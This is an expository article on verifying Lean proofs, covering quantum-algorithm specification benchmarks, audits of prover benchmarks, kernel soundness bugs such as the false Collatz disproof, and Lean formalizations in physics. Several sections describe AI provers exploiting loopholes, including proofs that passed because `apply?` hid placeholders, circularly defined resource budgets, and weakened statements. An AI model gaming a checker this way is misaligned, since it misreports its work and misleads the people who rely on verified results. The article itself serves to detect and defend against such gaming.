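In the new framework, a person states a problem separately from any solution. The statement lists the permitted inputs, the results that count as correct, the required probability of success, and limits on gates, memory and time. The main theorem asserts that some algorithm solves the problem, and an AI agent must supply a specific circuit to prove it. Lean derives both the success probability and the resource use from that circuit, so the agent can't prove that one circuit works and count the gates of another.

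For phase estimation with a three-bit answer, the circuit may use the controlled version of U at most seven times, along with 15 single-qubit gates and nine two-qubit CNOT gates. Its estimate must be within 1/8 of the true phase with probability at least 4/π², or about 41%. A proof that only assumed the circuit's effect would not meet these conditions.

People still have to read the problem. Zhang, Jing and colleagues give examples of what could go wrong. Someone could restrict the inputs to a string of zeros or define every answer as correct. An agent could also define the budget circularly, as whatever its circuit uses. If the intended limit is 100 CNOT gates and the circuit uses 1,000, Lean would then verify that 1,000 is at most 1,000.

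They report that, once people have audited the shared framework, less than 1% of the code behind each of nine algorithms needs human review. For phase estimation, this is about 85 lines out of 29,000. Someone who hasn't audited the framework has to read about 3,100 lines. The percentage is a poor measure of effort, since importing unused code would lower it, and one line defining a correct answer may need more thought than a hundred routine ones. But a physicist can reasonably read 85 lines closely.

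### Grading by people

*QuantumLean-Bench* (Goswami, Paulchoudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write formal versions of its answers to 932 problems in physics, chemistry, computing, cryptography, information theory and quantum machine learning. Instead of relying on Lean alone, human graders use a rubric to give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Unlike AxQM's grading, this means they can refuse full marks to code that compiles but assumes its conclusion. However, the scores depend on the graders' judgment, and grading takes much longer.

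GPT-5.4 got full marks on 96.1% of the problems in words but only 36.1% in Lean. Its average in Lean was 62.1% of the available points, which implies that about half of its formal answers earned one point and about an eighth earned none. AxQM measures proof synthesis, which is a different skill.

### Reuse as evidence for a definition

The AxQM team argues that its statements are less likely to contain such errors because they share so many definitions. In the median item, 84% of the definitions are reused. A wrong definition would then affect many theorems and probably make some of them false. The team has proofs of all 1,019 tasks, so each widely used definition has in effect been tested many times.

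The two inequalities that relate fidelity F to trace distance D, which are also a task in Lean-QIT-Bench, show how such a test works. Fidelity measures how similar two states are, and trace distance measures how easily an experiment can tell them apart. For any two states,

1 − F ≤ D ≤ √(1 − F²)

Some physicists define fidelity as the square of this F, so the two conventions are easy to mix up. Take two states that behave like ordinary probability distributions, (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). Their fidelity is 0.9 and their distance is 0.1, so the inequalities become 0.1 ≤ 0.1 ≤ 0.44, which is true. With the squared fidelity, 0.81, they become 0.19 ≤ 0.1 ≤ 0.59, and the left inequality is false. Nobody could prove the theorem in this form, so the mistake would be noticed.

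Proving the right-hand inequality would not have exposed the error. Squaring the fidelity only loosens that bound, so the inequality is still true and provable. A definition can therefore appear in many theorems without any of them testing the part that is wrong, so how often people reuse it matters less than whether some theorem would fail if it were changed.

Some mistakes pass nearly every such test. Suppose a library is meant to measure entropy in bits but uses the natural logarithm. Every entropy is then about 0.69 times its correct value. The entropy of two systems together is still at most the sum of their separate entropies, because the factor cancels. Only a theorem with a specific number in it, such as one stating that a completely random qubit has an entropy of 1 bit, would reveal the error.

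Reuse also doesn't help when the definitions are right but the theorem combines them badly. The phase-estimation task, for example, had a faulty hypothesis, and the trivial bound had two symbols in the wrong order. Of AxQM's three examples, only the distance formula has a faulty definition, and reuse would have helped there only if another theorem had connected distance with velocity.

The team doesn't claim to have eliminated these errors. One member checked the formal statements against the textbook, and three outside readers inspected the code and the statements. The team considers this too few people for a thorough evaluation and has asked physicists and Lean users to review the benchmark and report mistakes.

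## Audits of Lean proofs, benchmarks and the kernel

In 2026, several research groups audited proofs and statements that had already passed Lean's checks, as well as Lean itself. They found proofs with hidden gaps, formal statements that did not match the original problems, and bugs in the kernel. Mismatched statements, which had also appeared in the physics benchmarks, were by far the most common problem.

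### Proofs with hidden gaps

Vamshi and Yang, whose search method slightly improved scores on the physics benchmarks, also tried it on PutnamBench. Their software counted a proof as a success if it compiled and its text did not contain `sorry`. They then ran `#print axioms` on every success. Some proofs by the specialised prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B depended on `sorryAx`, meaning part of the proof was missing.

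The table shows how many of the 659 problems this model appeared to solve and how many of those solutions passed the audit. The last column gives the scores of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, whose proofs had no such gaps.

| Method and attempts per problem | DeepSeek-Prover, before audit | DeepSeek-Prover, after audit | Goedel-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 32 | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| Sampling, 128 | 18 | 10 | 22 |
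| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 26 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 36 |

The audit removed 4 and 8 successes from sampling and 11 and 19 from tree search, in each case between 31% and 44% of the total. With tree search, DeepSeek-Prover had seemed better than Goedel-Prover, but after the audit it was well behind.

At 128 attempts, the share of false successes was almost the same for both methods, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the gaps to tree search. But every proof that compiles raises the reward of the plan it followed, so a proof with a hidden gap can still draw further attempts towards a worthless plan.

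The known loophole involves `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a lemma to prove the current goal. It is meant to help people, so it suggests lemmas and fills the goal with a placeholder. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete, but in older versions a certain kind of type error could suppress the warning.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) includes an example from the 2005 Putnam competition. An n × n grid contains only 1 and −1, and its rows are orthogonal to each other. The task is to show that if an a × b block within the grid contains only 1s, then ab ≤ n. DeepSeek-Prover's proof rewrites ab and n in a more complicated form and then calls `apply?` to prove the inequality between them, which is the whole of the original task.

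The text scan missed such proofs because their files contain `apply?` but not the word `sorry`. The axiom check examines the finished theorem and everything it uses, so it lists `sorryAx` no matter which command inserted the placeholder. Vamshi and Yang ran it even on proofs without `apply?`, in case the model had used a trick nobody had described.

Lean's developers closed this loophole in version 4.20.0, but Vamshi and Yang were using 4.15.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find other loopholes.

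### Defects in benchmark statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also audited the problems in five widely used benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet (undergraduate textbook exercises), FormalMath (a large set ranging from Olympiad to undergraduate level), CombiBench (combinatorics) and ProverBench (mostly textbook problems, released by DeepSeek). Several exist in multiple versions, so the audit covered 13 versions with about 10,300 statements in all, many of them duplicates.

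The team wrote programs that look for common mistakes in Lean statements. The programs produced 4,833 warnings and in 398 cases proved an error, for example by finding a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses or an added axiom. The table covers a selection of the versions.

| Benchmark version | Statements | Warnings | Proved defects | Proved defects per 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 | 2.5 |
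| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 | 64 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 | 1.3 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 | 0.3 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 | 2.7 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 1 |

ProverBench stands out because it contains all 199 added axioms, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything. Without these axioms, its rate would be about 3 per 100, close to FormalMath's.

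Most of the warnings are about Lean's arithmetic. Lean gives every expression a value, so division by zero and the square root of a negative number both give 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0. One problem asks on which of six days a quantity P = t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But the Lean version declares t as a natural number, so 4 − 24 is 0 and P is 180, which makes the theorem false even though it looks exactly like the original problem.

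A statement that triggers a warning may still be correct, because another condition can rule out the dangerous case. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 of the ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 were real problems.

Other mistakes make a theorem too easy. A ProofNet-style exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p. The Lean version omits the requirement that p be prime, so a prover can choose p = 1 and use the subgroup with one element. An early CombiBench problem about a repeating sequence of letters assumes that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N and is always a period, because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and the statement is vacuously true.

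Unprovable statements lower provers' scores, and statements that are too weak raise them. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from solving none of them to solving three, and Kimina-Prover-8B went from none to two. Repairing the statements in ProofNet that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of mistake, so its overall score may look reasonable while many of the individual results are wrong.

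Correcting only the proved defects would not change scores much. If DeepSeek-Prover could solve 15% of FormalMath's 141 defective problems after correction, as it did in the sample of 20, its score would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. But no program can prove most mismatches between a problem's words and its Lean statement. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports mismatches in more than half of miniF2F's problems, including simplifications as well as errors, while the automatic checks had proved at most 13 defects in any version of that benchmark. The best accuracy for translating a problem and then proving it was 70% on the corrected set, compared with 40% on the original.

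Language models can help find these mismatches, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 detected about 90% of the errors, but only 24% to 30% of their alarms were correct. The models are accurate enough to help decide which statements a person should read first.

People make mistakes in audits too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrongly describe a missing hypothesis as a defect in the Lean version of an exercise about a linear map T on a vector space V. The task is to find a subspace U that T maps onto the whole range of T and that shares only the zero vector with T's null space. The exercise assumes that V has finite dimension, and the Lean version does not. The audit calls this assumption essential, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. The Lean version is therefore more general,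 and a proof of it also proves the exercise.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and an independent kernel called nanoda accepted it. But it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, so it didn't disprove the conjecture.

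A week later, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). It was in the kernel's handling of nested types, where the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, a family tree might consist of a name and a list of smaller family trees, so the family tree type appears inside the list type. The kernel generates a helper type to handle this. If the outer type had a parameter that its members never used, the parameter disappeared from the helper type and the kernel did not check it. Someone could put an expression of the wrong type there and use it to prove `False`, from which every other statement follows.

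The bug affected every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, because Lean checks such definitions before they reach the kernel. An attacker had to write a metaprogram, which runs during compilation, to send the definition directly to the kernel. The resulting proof used no axioms, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* notes, so `#print axioms` would not have revealed it. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could also be exploited against Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest.

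Nanoda did not have this bug, but the version that Kumar used had another, which its developer had fixed a week before the report about Lean's kernel. Both kernels accepted the proof because the old nanoda accepted the expression that Lean never checked. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the long Collatz file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. The postmortem mentions no genuine result that depended on the bug, and a proof is unlikely to have used it by accident. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. Anyone worried about an older proof can recheck it with a corrected kernel.

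AI systems soon found more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a model specialized in cybersecurity to look for mistakes in the kernel. Lean's release notes describe one bug he reported, in the test for whether two expressions are equal. This test never accepts a false equality, but it misses some true ones. For example, it might confirm that a equals b and b equals c, but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions that it had found equal, so the result for a and c depended on earlier checks. A carefully built input could exploit this to prove `False`. The kernel now stores only the result for each pair.

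*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical short proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. A bug outside the kernel, in how Lean extracts substrings, caused this and affected stable versions up to 4.33.1.

Experts disagree about how useful a second kernel is. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the additional bugs Selsam had found by then. This partly answers Paulson's objection, but testers had gone looking for these bugs, and none had misled a mathematician.

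### How to check an AI-written proof

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, the number theorist who had doubts about AlphaProof's relevance to research, suggests asking four questions about a Lean proof, particularly if AI wrote it. Does the Lean statement match the claim in words? Does the code compile? Does the proof use only the accepted axioms? Does a second kernel also accept the proof?

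A full check adds two steps, replaying the proof and running Comparator.

| Step | What it catches | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the statement and its definitions | A theorem about something else | The proof may be incomplete |
| Compile the code | Invalid steps and most uses of `sorry` | A placeholder may escape the warning |
| List the axioms | Hidden placeholders and added assumptions | A theorem may have bypassed the kernel |
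| Replay the proof | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | The kernel may have a bug |
| Run Comparator | A changed theorem or a forbidden axiom | The original statement may be wrong |
| Use independent kernels | Bugs in a single kernel | The kernels may share a bug |

**Reading the statement.** Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert would see this at once, but many statements depend on long definitions, where errors are harder to see. The company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they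 are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

By Buzzard's count, the Lean code for the main theorem formalized a different result altogether in about 38 of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026.

Very large proofs can be difficult to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. He recommends compiling unfamiliar code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because the code can run programs that delete files.

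Listing the axioms a proof depends on reveals hidden placeholders and any use of `native_decide`. This tactic settles a question by running compiled code, so the result depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, compiler bugs have already led to proofs of `False` through `native_decide`.

The list of axioms a theorem uses can change for harmless reasons. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes a short theorem about even numbers that uses two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in 4.36.0. The theorem had not changed, but the newer version automatically chose a different proof of a routine fact, and that proof used the axiom of choice.

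**Replaying the proof.** A metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel during compilation, so it can tamper with Lean's records and add a theorem that the kernel never checked. Lean4checker, which the Ax-Prover team used, and leanchecker avoid this by rechecking the compiled proofs without running the metaprograms. A kernel bug found in July 2026 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol could be exploited only from inside the same process, so Lean's release notes (2026) describe Comparator's users as unaffected. The Collatz bug was more serious because it still worked after the transfer to a separate process.

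To use Comparator, a person writes the intended theorem in a trusted file, and the prover puts its proof in another. Comparator checks that the second file proves the same theorem. An example configuration in its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, names the theorem and permits only the three usual axioms. The comparison prevents an AI system from changing a definition to make its task easier, but it does not catch mistakes in the trusted file.

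**Using independent kernels.** Since October 2026, Lean has included `lake check`, a command that replays a project in a sandbox. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) recommends the command's `--paranoid` option, which also runs four other kernels, including nanoda and lean4lean. Lean4lean closely follows the official kernel's design and had the same Collatz bug.

The remaining two are new. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, and proved it consistent, which means that no proof it accepts can establish `False`. The consistency proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it assumes that set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, so con-leche isn't fully independent of that kernel. Con-leche could also inherit a bug from Lean's compiler. A compiler for another programming language,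 Rust, is very unlikely to have the same bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, as con-ron, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so checking time is no reason to skip this step for a typical project. But de Moura warns that the current method can't handle the largest AI-written developments, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

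### Why no program checks the meaning

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested the checks on seven tiny Lean files that all compile. One contains a genuine proof, and the other six appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposed two of the six, and replaying the proof exposed another that had skipped the kernel. The other three used misleading definitions or types and passed every automatic check, including nanoda's, so Sonny could catch them only by reading the code.

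More kernels would not have helped, because a kernel receives only Lean code and cannot compare it with the English sentence or physical system that the code should describe.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a more deceptive example from Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Lean version uses the ordinary definitions of addition and prime numbers, but it in effect requires p + q − n = 0, with subtraction that stops at 0, instead of p + q = n. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even number from 6 upwards. For n = 20, for example, 3 + 3 − 20 gives 0. The online version of Comparator ran six kernel checks on the proof, and all six correctly accepted it. The formal statement is true, but it has almost nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

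Mismatches also occur when nobody intends to deceive. Artificial Wasteland used Buzzard's four questions to check 26 Lean files behind the mathematical claims on its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and 13 of the statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

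## Physics research checked in Lean

Researchers have also used Lean on physics that other people rely on and on a previously unproved conjecture. In four projects published between October 2025 and June 2026, AI's contribution ranged from almost nothing to finding the decisive proof, while people chose the definitions in all four.

### An error in a Higgs stability condition

In the Standard Model of particle physics, a field called the Higgs doublet gives other particles their mass. The two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension, adds a second such field. The model's potential V gives the energy of every combination of the two fields. V must have a lower bound, or the fields could release energy without end. Physicists call a potential with a lower bound stable.

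In 2006, Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a widely cited test for stability. It uses the fact that V depends only on a size K ≥ 0 (the sum of the squared lengths of the two doublets) and a vector k of length at most 1:

V = K · J₂(k) + K² · J₄(k)

J₂ comes from the quadratic terms of the potential and J₄ from the quartic terms. According to the 2006 paper, V is stable exactly when every k satisfies either J₄(k) > 0 or both J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

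This looks right if one fixes k and lets K grow. If J₄ is positive, the K² term eventually dominates. If J₄ is zero and J₂ isn't negative, V never falls below zero. V therefore has a lower bound in each direction k. But stability requires a single bound that works in all directions, and the separate bounds might decrease without limit.

Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found a potential for which they do. It has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ must be 0 because k has length at most 1. So J₂ is 0 as well, and the potential passes the 2006 test. Now take k = (cos t, −sin t, 0) for a small angle t. The lowest value of V in this direction is

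−J₂² / (4J₄) = −sin²t / (4(1 − cos t)²)

which is close to −1/t². It is about −100 at t = 0.1 and −10,000 at t = 0.01, so V has no lower bound. The Lean definition of stability puts the single bound first:

```lean
def PotentialIsStable (P : PotentialParameters) : Prop :=
  ∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet, c ≤ potential P H
```

The 2006 test in effect allowed a different c for each direction. The same change in the order of `∃` and `∀` made one of the quantum algorithm tasks trivial. Tooby-Smith's corrected condition requires a single c ≥ 0 such that, for every k, J₄(k) ≥ 0 and, if J₂(k) < 0, then J₂(k)² ≤ 4c · J₄(k). This keeps V from falling below −c in any direction.

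Tooby-Smith wrote the definitions and proofs without extensive use of AI, starting from the usual formula for the potential. The work was supposed to be a routine addition to Physlib, and the 2006 paper seemed easy to formalize and likely to be correct. Tooby-Smith believes its error is the first non-trivial one that formalization has found in a research-level physics paper.

The error probably matters little in practice. It affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the quartic terms, for which the 2006 conclusions still hold. Tooby-Smith worries that the literature contains many such errors, since this was one of the first research papers anyone had tried to formalize. One case isn't enough to establish how common they are, but suspicion of an error wasn't the reason for choosing this paper.

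A reader can check the counterexample by hand, so the correction doesn't depend on trusting Lean. Lean was useful because it required a proof of a step that readers had accepted for twenty years. But it checked only the code, and the article's printed formulas for the two doublets appear to have a wrong sign, since they make both terms of the potential positive. The kernel would have rejected that mistake in the Lean proof.

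### A corrected proof in quantum information

In the second project, people had found the error before anyone used Lean. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma is about telling quantum states apart. For a simpler version, suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and a test must rarely reject a fair coin. The chance that a biased coin passes the best such test shrinks exponentially with the number of flips, and in the long run each extra flip multiplies it by 0.6. The exponential rate of decrease is called the relative entropy of the two coins.

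The original quantum lemma gives the corresponding rate for distinguishing many copies of one quantum state from many copies of another. In the generalized version, the alternative can be any state from a large set, and its parts need not be independent copies. If the set consists of all states without entanglement, the lemma gives the rate at which a test can confirm that a source produces entanglement.

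Brandão and Plenio published a proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma in 2010. In 2022, researchers noticed a gap in a newer argument modeled on it, which led them to a gap in the original. Results that relied on the lemma, including a kind of second law of thermodynamics for entanglement, were also left without proofs. Two new proofs of the lemma followed. In *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) checked the one by Hayashi and Yamasaki because the other uses infinite-dimensional spaces, which Mathlib covers less well.

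Meiburg and colleagues found no serious error in the new proof, but two steps mishandled infinity. Relative entropy is infinite when one observation can rule out the alternative, as a single tail rules out a coin that always lands heads. The published proof subtracted one relative entropy from another, which is undefined when both are infinite, so they rearranged the equation to contain only sums. The other step started with any sequence of states and repeatedly reduced a gap between two quantities by a fixed factor. An infinite gap would stay infinite, so the proof has to start with a sequence that has a finite gap, which is easy to find.

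Meiburg and colleagues would have missed the subtraction error if they had chosen a more convenient definition. Under Mathlib's usual convention for undefined values, an infinite relative entropy would have become 0, which normally means that two states are identical. A coin that always lands heads would then have looked identical to a fair one. They allowed infinite values instead, which made the algebra harder but preserved the theorem's intended meaning.

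In October 2025, the main argument was complete, but it still relied on a few standard facts without Lean proofs. One was the data processing inequality, which states that processing two quantum states can't make them easier to tell apart. According to Physlib's *Quantum Information in Lean*, contributors finished proving these facts in April 2026. But in July, *Lean-Quantum* (Kasaura, Tsukamoto and colleagues, 2026) still described its own proof of the inequality as the last missing component. The two accounts don't quite agree, although Yamasaki worked on the July paper and also contributed code to the earlier library.

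Meiburg and colleagues mention language models only to contrast the models' plausible but unreliable arguments with Lean's proofs. Kasaura and colleagues divided the argument into many small lemmas, wrote the statements themselves, and used AI to look for proofs and for useful existing results. They also replaced a difficult optimization argument in the standard proof with simpler inequalities that were easier to formalize.

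### The free field and its borrowed theorems

Quantum field theory describes elementary particles and their interactions, but most of its successful theories have no rigorous mathematical definition. The free scalar field, whose particles have mass but never interact, is an exception. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) constructed this theory in Lean. Their version treats time as a fourth dimension of space, which turns the theory into a probability distribution over all possible fields.

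A single random number shows how to specify such a distribution. If x is normally distributed around zero with variance c, the average of e^(ijx) is e^(−cj²/2) for every number j, and these averages determine the distribution completely. For a field, a function J takes the place of j:

average of e^(iφ(J)) = exp(−½ ∬ J(x) C(x, y) J(y) dx dy)

Here φ(J) is the field averaged with weights J, and C(x, y) measures how strongly the field's values at the points x and y are correlated. C depends on the mass of the particles.

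The team proved that this distribution satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms. In physics, these "axioms" are five requirements that a field theory should meet, so the team had to prove each of them. One requirement is that rotating or shifting the four-dimensional space leaves the distribution unchanged. Another, reflection positivity, allows physicists to recover a quantum theory in ordinary time.

The first release assumed three mathematical results without proof: Minlos' theorem, which guarantees that a distribution with the averages above exists; Goursat's theorem from complex analysis; and a technical property of the functions J. All three are well established, so the main risk was that someone had stated them wrongly in Lean. The team and other Lean users later proved each assumption or found a way to do without it, and the result now depends only on Lean and Mathlib.

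People chose the definitions and the mathematical strategy, and worked with coding assistants such as Claude Code, GPT Codex and Gemini. Douglas and colleagues recall that such assistants could not write Lean well enough for the job in early 2025, but improved greatly during the nine-month project. Long algebraic calculations, which physicists consider routine, were among the hardest parts.

Nobody had doubted the theorem, so the work mainly showed that this kind of mathematical physics is now practical to formalize. The definitions could also help with theories whose particles interact, but those are much harder. For example, rigorously constructing the theory behind the strong nuclear force is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems.

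### A conjecture about a quantum algorithm

In *A Machine-Verified Proof of a Quantum-Optimization Conjecture* (June 2026), Kol, Ben-Shahar and colleagues reported a new result proved by a language model, Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm (QAOA), which searches for good solutions to problems with many possible arrangements.

The test problem has n spins in a ring, each pointing up or down, and the goal is to make as many neighbors as possible disagree. If n is even, alternating up and down makes all n pairs disagree. QAOA doesn't know this answer. It applies two operations alternately, p times each, with an adjustable angle every time. In 2014, Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann conjectured that, with the best choice of the 2p angles, the expected share of disagreeing pairs is exactly

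(2p + 1) / (2p + 2)

as long as n is at least 2p + 2. This is 3/4 for p = 1 and 5/6 for p = 2.

Earlier researchers had proved those two cases and had shown that no choice of angles can do better for any p. Mbeng, Fazio and Santoro separated the problem into p independent parts, each of which behaves like an arrow that the operations rotate. The share of pairs that fail to disagree is then

(1 + ε₁ + … + εₚ) / (2p + 2)

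where each ε is zero or positive and measures how far one arrow is from its target. To prove the conjecture, someone had to show that a single set of angles can bring every arrow to its target. Each arrow gives two equations, so there are 2p equations for the 2p angles. That doesn't guarantee a solution. The equation x² = −1 also has one unknown, and no real number solves it. Numerical searches had found suitable angles for values of p up to 128.

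Kol and colleagues formalized the algorithm, the ring and the known separation into arrows, partly with AI tools. They fixed the formal statement and then gave Claude the missing step to prove. Claude planned proofs in words, tested its conjectures numerically in Python, and revised its Lean code using the compiler's messages.

Claude's proof uses quantum signal processing, a technique from another part of quantum computing that no earlier paper on the conjecture had used. It turns the question about angles into one about a polynomial T, which must be zero at p particular points. Symmetry determines the other zeros, and the rules of quantum mechanics fix the scale:

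T(w) = (w^(2p+2) − 1) / ((2p + 2)(w + 1))

For p = 1, this is (w³ − w² + w − 1)/4. It is zero at w = i, as required, and also at 1 and −i. Known theorems then provide a second polynomial to go with T and convert the pair back into angles. The argument also explains why numerical searches had found 2ᵖ equally good sets of angles.

The final theorem covers the whole ring rather than just the arrows:

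```lean
theorem residualEnergy_isLeast {N P : ℕ} (hN_even : 2 ∣ N)
    (hP : 2 * P + 2 ≤ N) :
    IsLeast {e | ∃ γ β : Fin P → ℝ,
      residualEnergy (ringQAOA N) γ β = e} (1 / (2 * P + 2))
```

`IsLeast` means that some choice of angles γ and β reaches the value 1/(2P + 2) and that none goes below it. A reader has to check that `ringQAOA` describes the right algorithm and that `residualEnergy` is the share of pairs that agree. The fraction also needs checking, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, which would turn 1/(2P + 2) into 0. Energies are real numbers, so Lean uses ordinary division here.

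Kol and colleagues checked these definitions themselves. They had also formalized the separation into arrows, so a mistake in that step could not have gone unnoticed. They mention that Kunal Marwaha independently obtained results on the same problem. The theorem is about a perfect quantum computer, without the noise of real devices, solving a problem with an obvious answer. It is valuable because it gives the exact limit of a widely studied algorithm on a standard test.

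### Physics that has no rigorous proof

All four projects dealt with claims that mathematicians could in principle prove. Physicists accept many other results because independent calculations agree and experiments confirm them, even though nobody can derive them rigorously. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) proposes a way to formalize arguments for such results. Physical claims become named hypotheses of a theorem, and a dictionary states which mathematical object represents each physical quantity. Lean then checks everything that follows from the hypotheses.

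*AxQM* (2026) applies this scheme to the BCS theory of superconductivity. The theory's two physical assumptions become hypotheses. The dictionary identifies the experimentally measured energy gap with the mathematical quantity Δ, called the order parameter.

A textbook version of the theory at absolute zero shows how the parts fit together. The two assumptions lead to the gap equation

1 = g ∫₀ᵂ dε / √(ε² + Δ²)

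where g is the strength of the attraction and W is the range of energies over which it acts. The integral equals arsinh(W/Δ), so Δ = W / sinh(1/g). If g is 0.3, the gap is about a fourteenth of W. In Lean, this last step might look like this:

```lean
theorem gap_formula (g W Δ : ℝ) (hg : 0 < g) (hW : 0 < W) (hΔ : 0 < Δ)
    (gapEquation :
      1 = g * ∫ ε in (0 : ℝ)..W, 1 / Real.sqrt (ε ^ 2 + Δ ^ 2)) :
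    Δ = W / Real.sinh (1 / g)
```

This short version assumes the gap equation. A fuller version would derive it from the two physical assumptions.

| Claim | Role | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons attract each other slightly | Hypothesis | The material may behave differently |
| A simple family of states is enough | Hypothesis | The approximation may be poor |
| The measured gap is Δ | Dictionary entry | Δ may correspond to something else |
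| Δ = W / sinh(1/g) | Theorem | The hypotheses may not hold |

It is easy to match a symbol in a Lean proof with the wrong physical quantity. For example, breaking up a pair of electrons in a superconductor takes an energy of at least 2Δ, because it leaves two excited particles, each with an energy of at least Δ. Someone who matched the measured energy for breaking the pair with Δ would be wrong by a factor of two, even though the Lean proof would still be correct.

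Douglas's own example is the Seiberg–Witten solution, which uses the geometry of a family of curves to describe the low-energy behavior of a supersymmetric relative of the theory of the strong force. Physicists trust it, but a rigorous proof would first need a rigorous definition of the theory. Douglas lists eight physical hypotheses, H0 to H7. For the simplest case, the Lean proof shows that a solution exists and that the hypotheses determine it, apart from a choice of which charges to call electric and which magnetic. The proof also takes five classical mathematical theorems as axioms.

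Douglas had trouble writing hypotheses that were strong enough. One stated that a function F equals a known part plus a series of corrections, the first of which is c₁Λ⁴, where Λ is an energy scale. If c₁ can be any function, every F satisfies this, because one can subtract the known part from F, divide by Λ⁴ and call the result c₁. A theorem that a solution with this property exists would then be weaker than it seemed. Douglas added a rule for how each correction changes with scale. For example, doubling the argument of c₁ must divide its value by 4. Douglas recommends looking for such problems by asking, for every "there exists" in a hypothesis, what prevents someone from working backwards to a suitable choice.

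Another hypothesis was too strong. Following the usual textbook wording, it required a symmetry to return the variable u to its starting value after exactly four steps. But the symmetry only changes the sign of u, so u returns after two. The solution therefore could not satisfy the hypothesis, and a uniqueness theorem that assumed it would have been vacuous. Douglas noticed the mistake while trying to prove that the solution did satisfy it.

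Douglas also ran 278 checks comparing the formulas with independent numerical calculations. Such checks can also miss faults. One proposed set of axioms passed 62 numerical checks to 40 digits, but an AI model told to look for faults found three gaps in it. One axiom guaranteed that a suitable value existed at every point, but not that the values varied smoothly.

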